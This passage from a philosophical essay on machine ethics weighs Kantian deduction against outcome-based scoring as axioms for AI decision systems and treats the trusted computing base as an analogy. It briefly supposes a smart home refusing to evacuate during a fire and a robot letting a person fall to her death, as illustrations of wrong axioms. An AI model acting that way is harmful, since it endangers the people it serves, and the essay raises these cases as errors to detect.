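A consequentialist has a further reply: a system that ignores outcomes may have very few facts to get wrong and still be unreliable, because its axiom may be wrong. For a verdict to rest on a correct axiom and correct reasoning about the facts, both have to be right, so a rough measure of its reliability is

$$P(\text{axiom is right}) \times P(\text{facts lead to the right verdict, given the axiom}).$$

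In the two calculations above, the second factor was at least 0.95 for the five-premise deduction and 0.92 for the comparison of outcomes. At 0.95, the deduction loses its advantage if Kant's axiom is even 4% less likely, in relative terms, to be right than the scoring rule. Nobody can measure these probabilities, but moral philosophers disagree about the axioms by far more than 4%.

For example, if 600 drivers are late, Kant's test prohibits Ann from taking the back road to work, even though her trip inconveniences nobody and the system has every fact right. A Kantian would probably say that the maxim is badly worded and Ann's real principle is to take whichever road is less crowded. That may be true, but then the system has to trust whoever words the maxim, and relying on few facts does not protect it from bad wording.

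Predicted outcomes can also help to expose a bad axiom. If a smart home refuses to evacuate during a fire, anyone who looks at the result can see the error, but a system with no information about outcomes could not flag it. A Kantian can object that outcomes count against an axiom only if morality is at least partly about outcomes, which is the point in dispute. But Singh tested the formalization partly against moral intuitions, including that it should be able to prohibit killing, so a Kantian designer also needs some evidence from outside the axiom.

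The consequentialist's axiom is open to the same doubt, because even perfect predictions of outcomes do not determine how to weigh them. A robot that predicts perfectly and adds up severities may still let one person fall to her death to spare several others a gentle collision.

The choice of axiom would matter less if the philosopher Derek Parfit is right that the best versions of Kantian ethics, rule consequentialism and contractualism (which bases morality on principles that nobody could reasonably reject) agree about which acts are wrong. Stenseke discusses this view and notes that it is controversial. On Parfit's account, the principles that everyone could will are also the ones that would produce the best outcomes. If Parfit is right, whoever chooses the rules for a Kantian system could use predictions of outcomes to identify them, and those predictions would then be part of the system's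 trusted computing base.
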